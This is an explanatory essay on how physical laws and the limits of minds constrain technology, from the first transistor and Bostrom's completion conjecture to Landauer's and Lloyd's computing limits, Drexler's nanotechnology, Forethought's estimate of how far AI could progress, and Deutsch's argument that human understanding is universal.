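# Limits of mind and limits of physics in forecasts of technology

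## What nature allows, what a mind can work out and what it can build

Forecasts of technology have to account for two kinds of limit. The laws of physics limit what any machine could do, such as how fast it can send a signal or how little energy it can use for a calculation. A civilisation may stop long before it reaches those limits because it lacks the ideas, the tools, or the kind of mind that could have had the ideas. People disagree about how far apart the two kinds of limit are, and the answer affects forecasts of what technology might look like in a thousand years, or what minds unlike human ones might do with it.

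The laws of nature allowed the transistor long before anyone could build one. A transistor is a small piece of semiconductor (a material that conducts electricity worse than a metal but better than glass) in which a weak electrical signal controls a stronger one. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first at Bell Labs in December 1947. According to The Register (2012), they fixed gold foil to a plastic wedge, slit the foil at the tip to make two contacts very close together, and set these on a piece of germanium with a metal base. Electrons moved through germanium in the reign of Augustus exactly as they do now, and Roman goldsmiths could beat gold into foil. But chemists did not isolate germanium until 1886, and no Roman engineer had any reason to look for it.

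A device is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of nature and with the materials that exist. It is discoverable, for a given kind of mind, if minds of that kind could work out a design for it. It is buildable if they could also find the materials, tools, skill and money to make one. Physical possibility is the same for everyone, but discoverability and buildability depend on who is trying and for how long. A mind's reach, meaning the technologies it could work out and build, therefore has to be defined for a stated length of time. The transistor was outside the reach of human minds given one Roman lifetime, but within it given two thousand years. APS News' *Invention of the First Transistor* (2000) begins its account with Faraday, Maxwell and Hertz, whose nineteenth-century discoveries the inventors of 1947 could draw on.

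Arthur C. Clarke, the science-fiction writer, ran a similar thought experiment in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), in a chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints at length. Clarke wrote that Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin would each see how a diesel engine worked if shown one, though the workmanship might astonish them. None of them would understand a television set or a nuclear reactor, because they had no "mental framework" for electron beams, transistors or fission. Even a simple device could be very hard to explain to Archimedes, and Clarke's example was an early atomic bomb, which was in outline two lumps of metal brought together.

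*Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, a post on The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly's blog, calls this the "perplex the ancient" test and warns that Clarke seems to have drawn up his lists of expected and unexpected inventions without any data. The test also shows less about brains than it appears to. Clarke wrote that education and intelligence would not have helped, but he can only have meant the education of the time, since undergraduates learn how transistors work every year and, as far as anyone knows, have the same sort of brain that Archimedes had.

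An inventor can also have the idea but fail to build the machine. According to Clarke, Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819. He then spent much of his fortune and £17,000 of government money without finishing his engine. Clarke blames the engineering of the day, which could not make cogs and gears precisely enough for Babbage. The editor of Fabius Maximus puts more weight on money. In 1842 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, judged the programmable Analytical Engine worthless, and the editor thinks Parliament would probably have paid for it if Airy's verdict had been favorable. William Shockley, a teammate of Bardeen and Brattain, had earlier proposed a different transistor design, but according to The Register he could not get it to behave as his mathematics predicted.

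Physical possibility is probably the firmest of these limits, but people know it only through their current theories. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder (2010), in *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, distinguishes between what the laws of nature forbid, what they permit in theory but not in practice, and what is not possible yet. Her example of practical impossibility is detecting a single graviton, the hypothetical particle of gravity. A detector the size of Jupiter would not detect one in the lifetime of the universe, and any improvement would make the detector collapse into a black hole. She argues that nobody can be certain that something is truly impossible, because a proof applies to a mathematical description of the world and no one can verify that the description is correct.

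Clarke's chapter gives the example of a physicist in 1890 who is told that two pieces of uranium could release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal. He would have answered that the energy has to come from somewhere, and listed chemical reactions, batteries, compressed gas and flywheels as the possible sources. He would have added that the figure was more than a million times what the most powerful chemical reaction could supply. His reasoning would have correctly relied on the conservation of energy, but his list of sources was incomplete.

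### The Technological Completion Conjecture

People can often show that a device is physically possible well before they can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this work "theoretical applied science". Researchers derive a system's properties from established physical laws, or simulate it on a computer, before the tools to make it exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, considers this arguably the best method for judging whether an imagined technology is feasible. He also proposes an answer to whether the gap between the possible and the actual will eventually close.

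His Technological Completion Conjecture says that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, it will eventually yield "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". "Possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture concerns capabilities, so people becoming able to fly would satisfy it even if no one built every flying machine that would work. It sets no date and does not imply that anyone will use the capability. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, extends the claim to all technological capabilities that the laws of physics allow, a stronger thesis that a single trivial exception would refute.

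Bostrom supports the idea by comparing all the basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where the sand is poured determines which parts of the box fill first, but with enough pouring the whole box fills. He reasons that neglected technologies become easier to develop as instruments and general understanding improve, until they take very little effort. The analogy assumes that research can reach every one of these capabilities.

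Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some possible technology might be so difficult to develop that it stays out of reach "even after an indefinitely prolonged development effort". Or an important capability might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. That kind of neglect depends on choices, money and institutions. The limits of minds matter in the first case, where Bostrom's wording leaves open whose effort he means. Chimpanzees that remained chimpanzees would presumably never produce a transistor, however long they tried.

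Let *P* be the set of important basic capabilities that nature allows, and let *R*(*m*) be the part of *P* that minds of kind *m* could obtain with unlimited time. The conjecture then amounts to the claim that *R*(*m*) = *P* for whatever minds do the research, provided that they keep at it and neglect nothing important. Whether it is true may depend on the kind of mind. Let *h* be a human-scale mind, meaning one with about the memory and structure of a human brain, whatever it runs on. Suppose that some technology in *P* lies outside *R*(*h*), but that human-scale minds could build a different kind of mind that could develop it. The conjecture is then false for human-scale minds working alone but may still be true for a civilisation that includes the minds they build. On this wider reading, difficulty makes the conjecture false only if some capability in *P* is too hard for every mind in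 the chain that starts with human beings.

Nobody has established whether humans can create a mind greater than their own. The list of conceivable minds in *The Universe of Minds* (2014) includes both minds that can create a greater mind and self-aware minds that cannot. Hossenfelder counts the brain's finite capacity and speed among the causes of practical impossibility, and adds that evolution or design might improve the brain, though it is far from clear that the improvement could go on without limit. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, remarked that all inventions so far have come by way of the human intellect. The record of past inventions is therefore little help in finding the limits of human minds, because it contains only things they could invent and no trace of anything permanently beyond them.

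Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for having capabilities close to the maximum that anyone could feasibly achieve. He still uses it in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what would give life a point once technology had made human labour unnecessary. If the conjecture is true and research does not stop, a civilisation eventually reaches maturity. But here again, what is feasible depends on whose effort counts. A society of human-scale minds might obtain everything within its reach and stop progressing while still far short of the maximum, and its members could easily mistake this for maturity.

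### Using, checking, explaining and inventing

"Beyond human understanding" can describe several different failures, and the history of the transistor shows how they differ. To use a device, a person needs to know what to do to it and what will come out. Nearly everyone with a telephone uses transistors this way. Checking that a device works requires a test whose result a person can read. Bardeen and Brattain had one on 16 December 1947, when their arrangement of gold foil and germanium gave reliable power gain. They knew then that they had succeeded, according to Bunk's *How the First Transistor Worked*, which includes part of an article from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

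Explaining why the device works is harder. IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked* points out that even the inventors did not fully understand their transistor. They had still invented it, because they arrived at a working design that nobody had given them, so invention evidently does not require a complete explanation.

Knowing the physics is also not enough to get a device built. Shockley had a theory but no working transistor. In *Echoes of the Past*, Kaufman, Kesler and colleagues (2023) set out to make replicas of the original transistor for the seventy-fifth anniversary of its invention. They could draw on all the semiconductor physics of the intervening decades, but they still had to rediscover how to form the contacts. Kaufman and colleagues observe that making things work takes knowledge of the art as much as of the physics.

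Clarke's test concerns whether a mind can explain a technology. Archimedes could not have explained why a television set worked, but he could have learned to switch it on and to tell whether it had a picture. A technology is within a mind's reach only if that mind could invent and build it. A mind may still be able to use, check and perhaps even explain a technology beyond its reach once someone else has supplied it. Philosophers use the term "cognitive closure" for a mind's structural inability to grasp some truth or concept. Closure most directly limits what a mind can explain, and the mind might still be able to use or check the device.

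### How one mind can differ from another

Minds might differ from human ones in speed, size (the memory and connections within a single mind), number, and organisation, meaning both how one mind is arranged internally and how a group divides and combines its work. *The Universe of Minds* gives examples of most of these, including a very fast human mind, a mind based mainly on vast storage, and several kinds of hive mind.

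In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

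The speed of a mind corresponds to speed superintelligence, and the number of minds in a group, together with the group's organisation, corresponds to collective superintelligence. Quality superintelligence corresponds most closely to the organisation of a single mind. Size fits less neatly, because a mind with many times the memory and connections of a human brain would count as a quality superintelligence only if the extra capacity made it better at thinking. A person who remembered every book in a library perfectly but had ordinary powers of reasoning might not count.

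Different forms of superintelligence suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do best on tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence could do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

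Bostrom says that the forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach, meaning the tasks each can do itself, but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually create the others. The claim about indirect reach is strong, because it implies that a mind that thinks faster than a person, but no better, could work out how to make a mind that thinks better. The wider reading of the completion conjecture depends on this being possible.

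Speed and quality of thought are also hard to separate. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that if an agent and its surroundings speed up at the same rate, their interaction changes only in pace. If only the agent speeds up, it can do more reasoning before each decision. This usually improves its decisions, and one might fairly call the improvement an increase in intelligence.

Uploads are the clearest way to think about speed by itself. An upload, also called a whole brain emulation, is a human mind reproduced in software from a detailed copy of a brain. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), following Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), defines it as a computer simulation that reproduces how events inside a brain cause one another, "at a relevant level of grain". Grain here means the level of detail. Copying whole neurons might be enough, or the software might have to reproduce events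 at individual synapses or molecules.

The participants in that survey put a median probability of 90% on digital minds being possible in principle, but the question was about computer systems with subjective experience. An upload's reach depends only on whether it reasons as the original person did. If it does, it should have about the same reach as that person when run at the original speed. If it ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would get through a thousand years of thought in one calendar year. It would still be a human-scale mind, because it would have the same memory capacity and working memory (the few items that a mind can hold and manipulate at once).

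## How physical limits on technology are calculated

An upload running a thousand times faster than a brain would need a computer fast enough to support it, and the laws of nature limit what any computer can do with a given amount of energy, matter and space. A physical ceiling is the most that those laws allow for some measurable quantity, such as operations per joule. (Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule.) Some laws apply to every possible design, so a handful of physical constants is enough to start calculating these ceilings. This is possible even though nobody knows how people will build computers in a thousand years, or even in ten, as the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) acknowledges in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*.

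### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The best-known limit is on how little heat a computer can release. In the early 1960s the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that only logical operations that destroy information have to release heat, correcting the mathematician John von Neumann's suggestion, made around 1950, that every logical operation must release some minimum amount. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and as *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) points out, their exact values are lost. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so anyone who sees the output can work out the input.

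Lloyd explains why destroying information should require energy. The microscopic laws of physics are one-to-one, meaning that two different starting states never lead to the same final state. If a machine resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the difference between the two possible starting states must therefore survive somewhere else. If it survives in another bit of the computer, the machine has only moved the information. Otherwise it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which raises the entropy of the surroundings (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements they could be in) by at least *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At temperature *T*, that means releasing at least *kT* ln 2 of heat.

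Boltzmann's constant is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, room temperature is about 300 kelvin, and ln 2 is 0.693. Multiplying them gives a minimum of 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so one joule can erase at most a little over 3 × 10²⁰ bits. This maximum depends on temperature. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, it is a hundred times higher.

Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, some 35,000 times Landauer's minimum. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how much of this gap CMOS, the current type of chip, could close. They allowed for the extra energy a transistor needs to hold a bit reliably, which brought the energy per switch to between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They then assumed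 that a highly efficient chip would switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for each simple arithmetic operation, and added the energy used to charge the wires and lost through idle transistors. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about two hundred times better than the chips of 2023. At the doubling time of 2.7 years that they cite for recent hardware, chips would reach this efficiency in about twenty years. The estimate applies only to CMOS, and a different kind of chip could exceed it.

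Reversible computing avoids Landauer's limit by never destroying information. The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any computation using only operations that can run backwards. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. The gate keeps the inputs, so no information is lost and Landauer's limit on heat does not apply. This takes extra memory, though Bennett found a way to reuse most of it.

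Real machines make errors, however, and correcting an error means erasing the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd point out that a reversible computer must therefore dissipate energy in proportion to the number of steps it takes, no matter how low its error rate. A lower error rate still reduces the energy dissipated, and nobody has derived a smallest possible error rate. So the room-temperature limit of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule limits computing only for machines that erase bits as they go.

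### Speed, memory and size

A computer's energy also limits how fast it can work. In quantum mechanics, energy corresponds to frequency, so a system with little energy can only change slowly. Margolus and Levitin showed in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system needs at least *h*/(4*E*) seconds to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first, where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible energy and *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

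A bit can therefore flip back and forth between two states at most 4*E*/*h* times per second. Margolus and Levitin proved that a system passing through a long series of different states can take at most half as many steps per second, or about 3 × 10³³ for each joule. The machine must contain this energy but can in principle reuse it for the next step, unlike the energy in Landauer's limit, which turns into heat.

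The theorem limits how quickly a system can move between distinguishable states, and people usually count each change of state as one computer operation. In *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, Jordan (2017) describes a quantum computer for which that count fails. It would carry out any number of operations in about the time the theorem requires for flipping a single bit. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the timings are all correlated, so the operations still happen in the right order. Successive states overlap so heavily that the whole computation passes through only about three fully distinguishable ones. Jordan concludes that energy alone does not cap computing speed, and that a cap also requires limits on how densely a machine can pack information and how fast it can send signals. Landauer had earlier criticized people for publishing quick, rough arguments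 from energy to speed.

The limit on information density comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A region of limited size and energy has only so many possible states, and quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from dividing them ever more finely. If *R* is the region's radius, *E* its energy, *c* the speed of light and *ħ* Planck's constant divided by 2π, the region can hold at most 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits. Writing the energy as mass makes this easier to use, since the limit is then 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculates that a hydrogen atom could hold at most about four million bits, and a proton 44. Nobody knows how to store close to four million bits in a hydrogen atom, and Sandberg warns that the true limit may well be lower.

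The speed of light limits how well the parts of a machine can work together. Ho and colleagues calculate that light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Parts further apart than that cannot exchange a signal within one cycle even in a vacuum, and signals in real wires are slower. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to travel the width of the Earth, during which the chip would complete nearly 80 million cycles. The faster the parts run, the smaller the machine must be for them to stay synchronised, which also matters for very large minds.

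Gravity limits size too. Sandberg asks how big a ball of diamond could be before its own weight crushed the bonds between its atoms. He compares the pressure at the centre with the energy of a carbon bond and gets a maximum radius of about 9,760 kilometres, about 1.5 times the Earth's. If the material were half as dense but equally strong, the ball could be twice as wide and four times as heavy. This limit depends on the strength of chemical bonds as well as the laws of physics, so it applies to any object held together by these bonds but not to a neutron star.

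### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Lloyd combined several of these limits in an imaginary computer he called the "ultimate laptop". It has a mass of one kilogram, fills one litre, and computes as much as physics allows.

Lloyd calculates the computer's speed by assuming that all the energy in its one kilogram of matter, *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, goes into logical operations. Multiplying this energy by 4/*h* gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Margolus and Levitin's rate for long series of states would halve the result, which makes little difference at this scale. Dividing the energy among more processors does not increase the total speed, because each then runs proportionally slower.

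Lloyd calculates the memory by imagining the whole kilogram turned into radiation inside the litre and counting how many states it could be in. The radiation would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and an entropy of 4*E*/3*T*, or 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing the entropy by *k* ln 2 gives 2 × 10³¹ bits. This limit is much lower than the roughly 10⁴² bits that Bekenstein's less detailed formula allows in the same space.

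Each bit could then flip about 10¹⁹ times a second. A bit would flip nearly ten billion times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross ten centimetres, so the laptop would have to work as an enormous number of almost separate computers. Squeezing it would bring the parts closer together, up to the extreme case of a one-kilogram black hole, which is vastly smaller than an atom. Lloyd calculates that the black hole would still do 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but on only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and that a signal could get round it in about the time one bit takes to flip. Bekenstein's formula gives the same number of bits for that mass and radius, because a black hole stores as much as the formula allows.

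Lloyd compares the state of the laptop's memory to a thermonuclear explosion. To get rid of its errors, the laptop would have to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the power output of the Sun, and even then it would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Lloyd takes this as a sign that any real computer would have to run well below the maximum speed. He also describes a less extreme version made of ordinary matter, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus and flips the bits with the electromagnetic forces between nuclei and electrons. It would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second on 10²⁵ bits.

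Other physical effects may lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that, because of gravity, Lloyd's figure for the laptop is about a thousand times too high if the laptop works in parallel and about a billion times too high if it works serially. For the version made of ordinary matter, the same argument lowers the limit only from 10⁴⁰ to 10³⁹. Lloyd claimed only that no computer could exceed his limits, not that any could reach them, so a stricter limit does not contradict him.

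### A ceiling on all future computing

Physicists can do the same kind of calculation for the total amount of computation a civilisation can ever do. Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* starts from the observation that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If the acceleration continues, galaxies beyond a certain distance will recede so fast that no signal from here can ever reach them. A civilisation would therefore have access to a limited amount of matter, even if it lasted forever.

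Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Machines that travel more than halfway to the horizon are too late to send anything back, so the civilisation can collect energy from only an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of space also stretches the returning radiation, which leaves it with an eighth of its energy on average. The civilisation therefore collects one sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

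They then divide by the energy needed to process one bit, *kT* ln 2. An accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, which they calculate to be about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and cooling a computer below it would take a constant supply of energy. The result is 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. This is close to the maximum number of operations the whole universe can have performed so far, which Lloyd calculates as 10¹²⁰ in *Computational capacity of the universe*.

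From this Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and with it computing power, doubles every eighteen months to two years. Reaching 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ from a single bit takes 399 doublings, or just under 600 years at eighteen months each. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that the world's electronic computers already perform about 10²¹ operations per second in total, and doubling from there would reach the limit in roughly 450 years.

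The bound is very generous in most respects, since it supposes that people can convert whole galaxies into energy without waste. It may be too strict in one respect, because dividing by *kT* ln 2 assumes that processing each bit takes at least that much energy, and a reversible computer with few errors might use less. The 600 years is only the latest point by which the doubling must stop. The calculation of Ho and colleagues suggests that the present kind of chip will reach its limits within decades.

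### Designs that show what is possible

These results are all upper bounds. They rule out every design that would exceed some figure, including designs nobody has thought of, but they do not show that anyone can get close to it. Showing that a given performance is possible takes a working device, or at least a design that holds up when checked against known physics. A claim based on such a design fails if the designer has overlooked something. An upper bound fails if the law behind it is wrong or does not apply, as Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible computing.

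Drexler uses theoretical applied science, which he also calls exploratory engineering, to show that physics allows at least a certain level of performance. His main example is *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book about machines with parts a few atoms across. He proposed building them by bringing reactive molecules together in precise positions, one after another. He designed bearings, gears and computers out of stiff, diamond-like materials, and calculated how friction, heat and the constant jiggling of atoms would affect them. He left wide margins in his designs because he wanted to show that machines at least this good were possible, which did not require finding the best design.

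Sandberg uses several figures from Drexler's designs. One design is a memory that would store each bit as a hydrogen or fluorine atom at a certain place on a carbon chain. Including the reading equipment, it would need about ten atoms per bit and hold about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Another is a mechanical computer in which tiny sliding rods block each other or let each other pass. It would switch in about a nanosecond and could not go much faster, because a push travels along a rod at the speed of sound in diamond, around 17 kilometres per second.

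A kilogram of Drexler's memory would hold around 10²⁴ bits. The upper limit for Lloyd's one-kilogram, one-litre laptop is 2 × 10³¹ bits, about ten million times more. If Drexler's design is sound, the most that a machine of that mass and volume could ever store lies between these two numbers. Most of the gap arises because Drexler's design stores bits in atoms, while Lloyd's limit assumes that the atoms are turned into radiation.

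Chemists disputed whether the designs were sound. The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001, and again in a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, he argued that a machine could not place atoms one by one because its "fingers" would also be made of atoms. They would be too fat to fit into the tiny space where a reaction happens, and the atoms they carried would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that cells already use enzymes and ribosomes to build complicated molecules very precisely. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can make only materials that chemistry in water allows, which would exclude most of what Drexler wanted to build.

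A committee of the US National Research Council examined the question in 2006 and recommended experiments. It accepted that theoretical calculations about such systems were possible, but found that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the systems could carry out, how fast they would run or how many errors they would make.

Neither side had a law of nature that settled the matter. Smalley questioned how the parts could be made, which mostly does not affect Drexler's calculations of how a finished gear or rod would behave. Those calculations are probably the stronger half of the book. Other researchers have since simulated such gears, and Sandberg reports that they could turn at up to 100 billion revolutions per second. The simulations do not show that anyone could make the gears, although someone may still find a method that was lacking in 1992.

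### Forethought's estimate of how far AI could go

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) combines ceilings and guesses to estimate how many orders of magnitude effective compute could grow by. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The estimate leaves out anything people might do to slow the growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation, and describe it as a rough note in which they have limited confidence.

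The calculation started with software and used the human brain as its reference point. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, and a person learns for thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds), a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ operations. Because GPT-6 did not yet exist, the calculation assumed that its training would exceed GPT-4's by the same factor by which GPT-4's had exceeded GPT-2's, which gave 10²⁹ operations. If each of those operations is equivalent to one in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 10⁵ times less efficiently than a person, and the learning efficiency of software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

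They then add an allowance for improvements on the brain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (August 2025) lists the factors behind this step.

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than one lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching and better data | 3 to 300 times |
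| Freedom from the physical constraints of a brain | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Better communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying all the low figures gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying all the high ones gives fourteen. Forethought cut the top of the range to ten because fourteen seemed extreme and some of the factors might overlap. Most of the individual figures are qualified with "maybe" or "plausibly". The largest factor rests on a rule of thumb that a language model should train on about twenty pieces of data for each of its adjustable parameters. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only 10⁹ pieces of data in thirty years, counting one piece per second. But a second of seeing and hearing might reasonably count as much more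 than one piece, which would make the shortfall smaller.

The March 2025 version of Davidson and colleagues' note gives a software figure of twelve orders of magnitude. This is the midpoint of a range of nine to fifteen, the sum of five orders of magnitude to match the brain and four to ten beyond it. In their 14 February draft, they used a higher top end and arrived at thirteen.

The estimate for chips starts from Landauer's limit of 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues suppose that an operation on two 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, eight because two numbers go in and only one comes out, and a couple more in intermediate steps. The ceiling is therefore 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put present chips at about 10¹³, which leaves room for six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement, rounded down to six. The two-hundredfold gain that Ho and colleagues allow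 for current chip technology would provide just over two of those orders of magnitude. Ten erasures per operation is optimistic for any circuit like today's, since Ho and colleagues think that even a 4-bit operation needs at least 30 transistor switches, each using at least ten times Landauer's minimum energy. Reversible computing, however, could raise the ceiling.

The last part is the number of chips, which they measure by the energy available to run them. AI used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and they suppose this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or five orders of magnitude rounded down. Capturing all the Sun's light would add another nine, for fourteen in total. The nine is consistent with the geometry, since the Earth intercepts only about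 one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

| Step | Orders of magnitude | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Software, up to the efficiency of a brain | 5 | An assumed training run and an estimate of the brain's computing power |
| Software, beyond the brain | 7 (range 4 to 10) | The guesses in the table above |
| Chips | 6 | Landauer's limit, with a guess at the erasures per operation |
| AI's share of electricity | 2 | An assumption about the economy |
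| Solar power on Earth | 3 | The sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| Solar power in space | 9 | The total output of the Sun |

Better software and better chips together would give 18 orders of magnitude. Adding chip production with energy captured on Earth brings the total to 23, and using all the Sun's energy brings it to 32. Each total was one order of magnitude higher in the February draft.

Later figures suggest that the assumption about GPT-6 was too high for 2026 AI systems. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, estimates that training a leading model takes about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 2026 and will take 2 × 10²⁸ in 2028. Forethought's own paper of August 2025 uses 10²⁸ for a future AI that could automate AI research. A run of 10²⁹ is still plausible by the end of the decade, since Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that the chip supply could support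 a run of 9 × 10²⁹ by 2030. With the forum post's 2026 figure, the gap between AI and the brain shrinks from five orders of magnitude to three, and the software total from twelve to ten. The limit does not change, because a smaller training run only means that AI starts closer to it.

The two software steps also rest on different kinds of evidence. The brain shows that human-level learning is possible with the amount of computing a brain does, though estimates of that amount are uncertain. For the seven orders of magnitude of improvement beyond the brain, no law like Landauer's sets a limit, and there is no design like Drexler's that anyone could check. Forethought itself acknowledges a reason for doubt, since gains this large would far exceed any on record. The largest it cites is a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training GPT-2.

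## Whether some things are beyond human understanding in principle

Physics sets no known limit on what a mind can explain. The physical limits on computing apply to energy, memory and speed, and a machine could reach all of them without encountering a fact it could not understand. Philosophers have long asked whether some things are permanently beyond human understanding. The answer matters for technology because if inventing a device required understanding such a thing, human-scale minds could not invent it however long they tried.

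The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, defends explanatory universality, the claim that people can understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. His opponents believe in cognitive closure, the view that some things are beyond human understanding in principle. The best known are the philosophers Colin McGinn and Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky, whom critics often call the "new mysterians".

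### Deutsch's argument for universality

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, an episode of his interview programme, asked Deutsch why he expects artificial intelligences to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Physical processes are computable, so a universal computer could simulate any of them if it had enough time and memory.
2. A universal computer can run any program, and the human brain is a universal computer.
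3. People can create explanations, as any other being that does science must.
4. Only memory and speed can therefore limit what people understand, and people can extend both.

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of rules. He showed that one such machine, a universal computer, could imitate all the others if someone wrote their rules on its tape. Deutsch extended the idea from calculations to physical events. A brain is a physical object, so a universal computer could in principle reproduce everything that happens in it.

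A believer in closure might answer that other beings could have special hardware for concepts that human brains cannot hold. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing the concentrations of chemicals. An artificial device could do the same job by working out which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust. If someone were born without the part of the brain needed for love or mathematical insight, engineers could in principle build a replacement.

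The premise about explanations concerns software, and Deutsch uses it to separate people from animals. He attributes the complicated behavior of a wolf chasing a rabbit through an unfamiliar forest to an inherited program, which would make another wolf do the same in the same place. A dog stuck in a bush shakes itself until it gets out, because it has no notion of making things temporarily worse to escape. People can make up a story about a wolf, which Deutsch considers the same kind of activity as forming an explanation. Patel was not convinced, citing a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle. If a cat can be creative up to a point, he argued, perhaps people are also creative only up to a point.

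Deutsch concludes that anyone who builds a computer faster than a brain has also built something people can use to think faster, and that the same goes for memory. The physicist Howard Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, summarises its optimistic view that all regularities in nature have explanations, so every problem is soluble, and people fail to solve a problem because they have not acquired the necessary knowledge.

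### The comparison with magic

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch quotes the remark in his book and, according to the science journalist John Horgan's Scientific American article *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, answers that accepting it is like going back to magic, or to explaining natural events by the whims of gods.

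His conversation with Patel suggests why he thinks so. Anyone can say that something is impossible to understand, and nobody can refute the claim until someone understands it. But people could defend any claim this way. Deutsch's example was the theory that a robot had replaced Patel a minute earlier and was reciting a prepared script. He therefore wants a reason for each supposed impossibility. Mathematicians have given one for undecidable statements, which a given system can neither prove nor disprove. He argues that even those would not make nature incomprehensible. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it down as *f*(*x*) and study its properties, though they could not use it to make predictions.

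Horgan thinks Rees has the more scientific position, because natural selection shaped people to reproduce and not to understand black holes.

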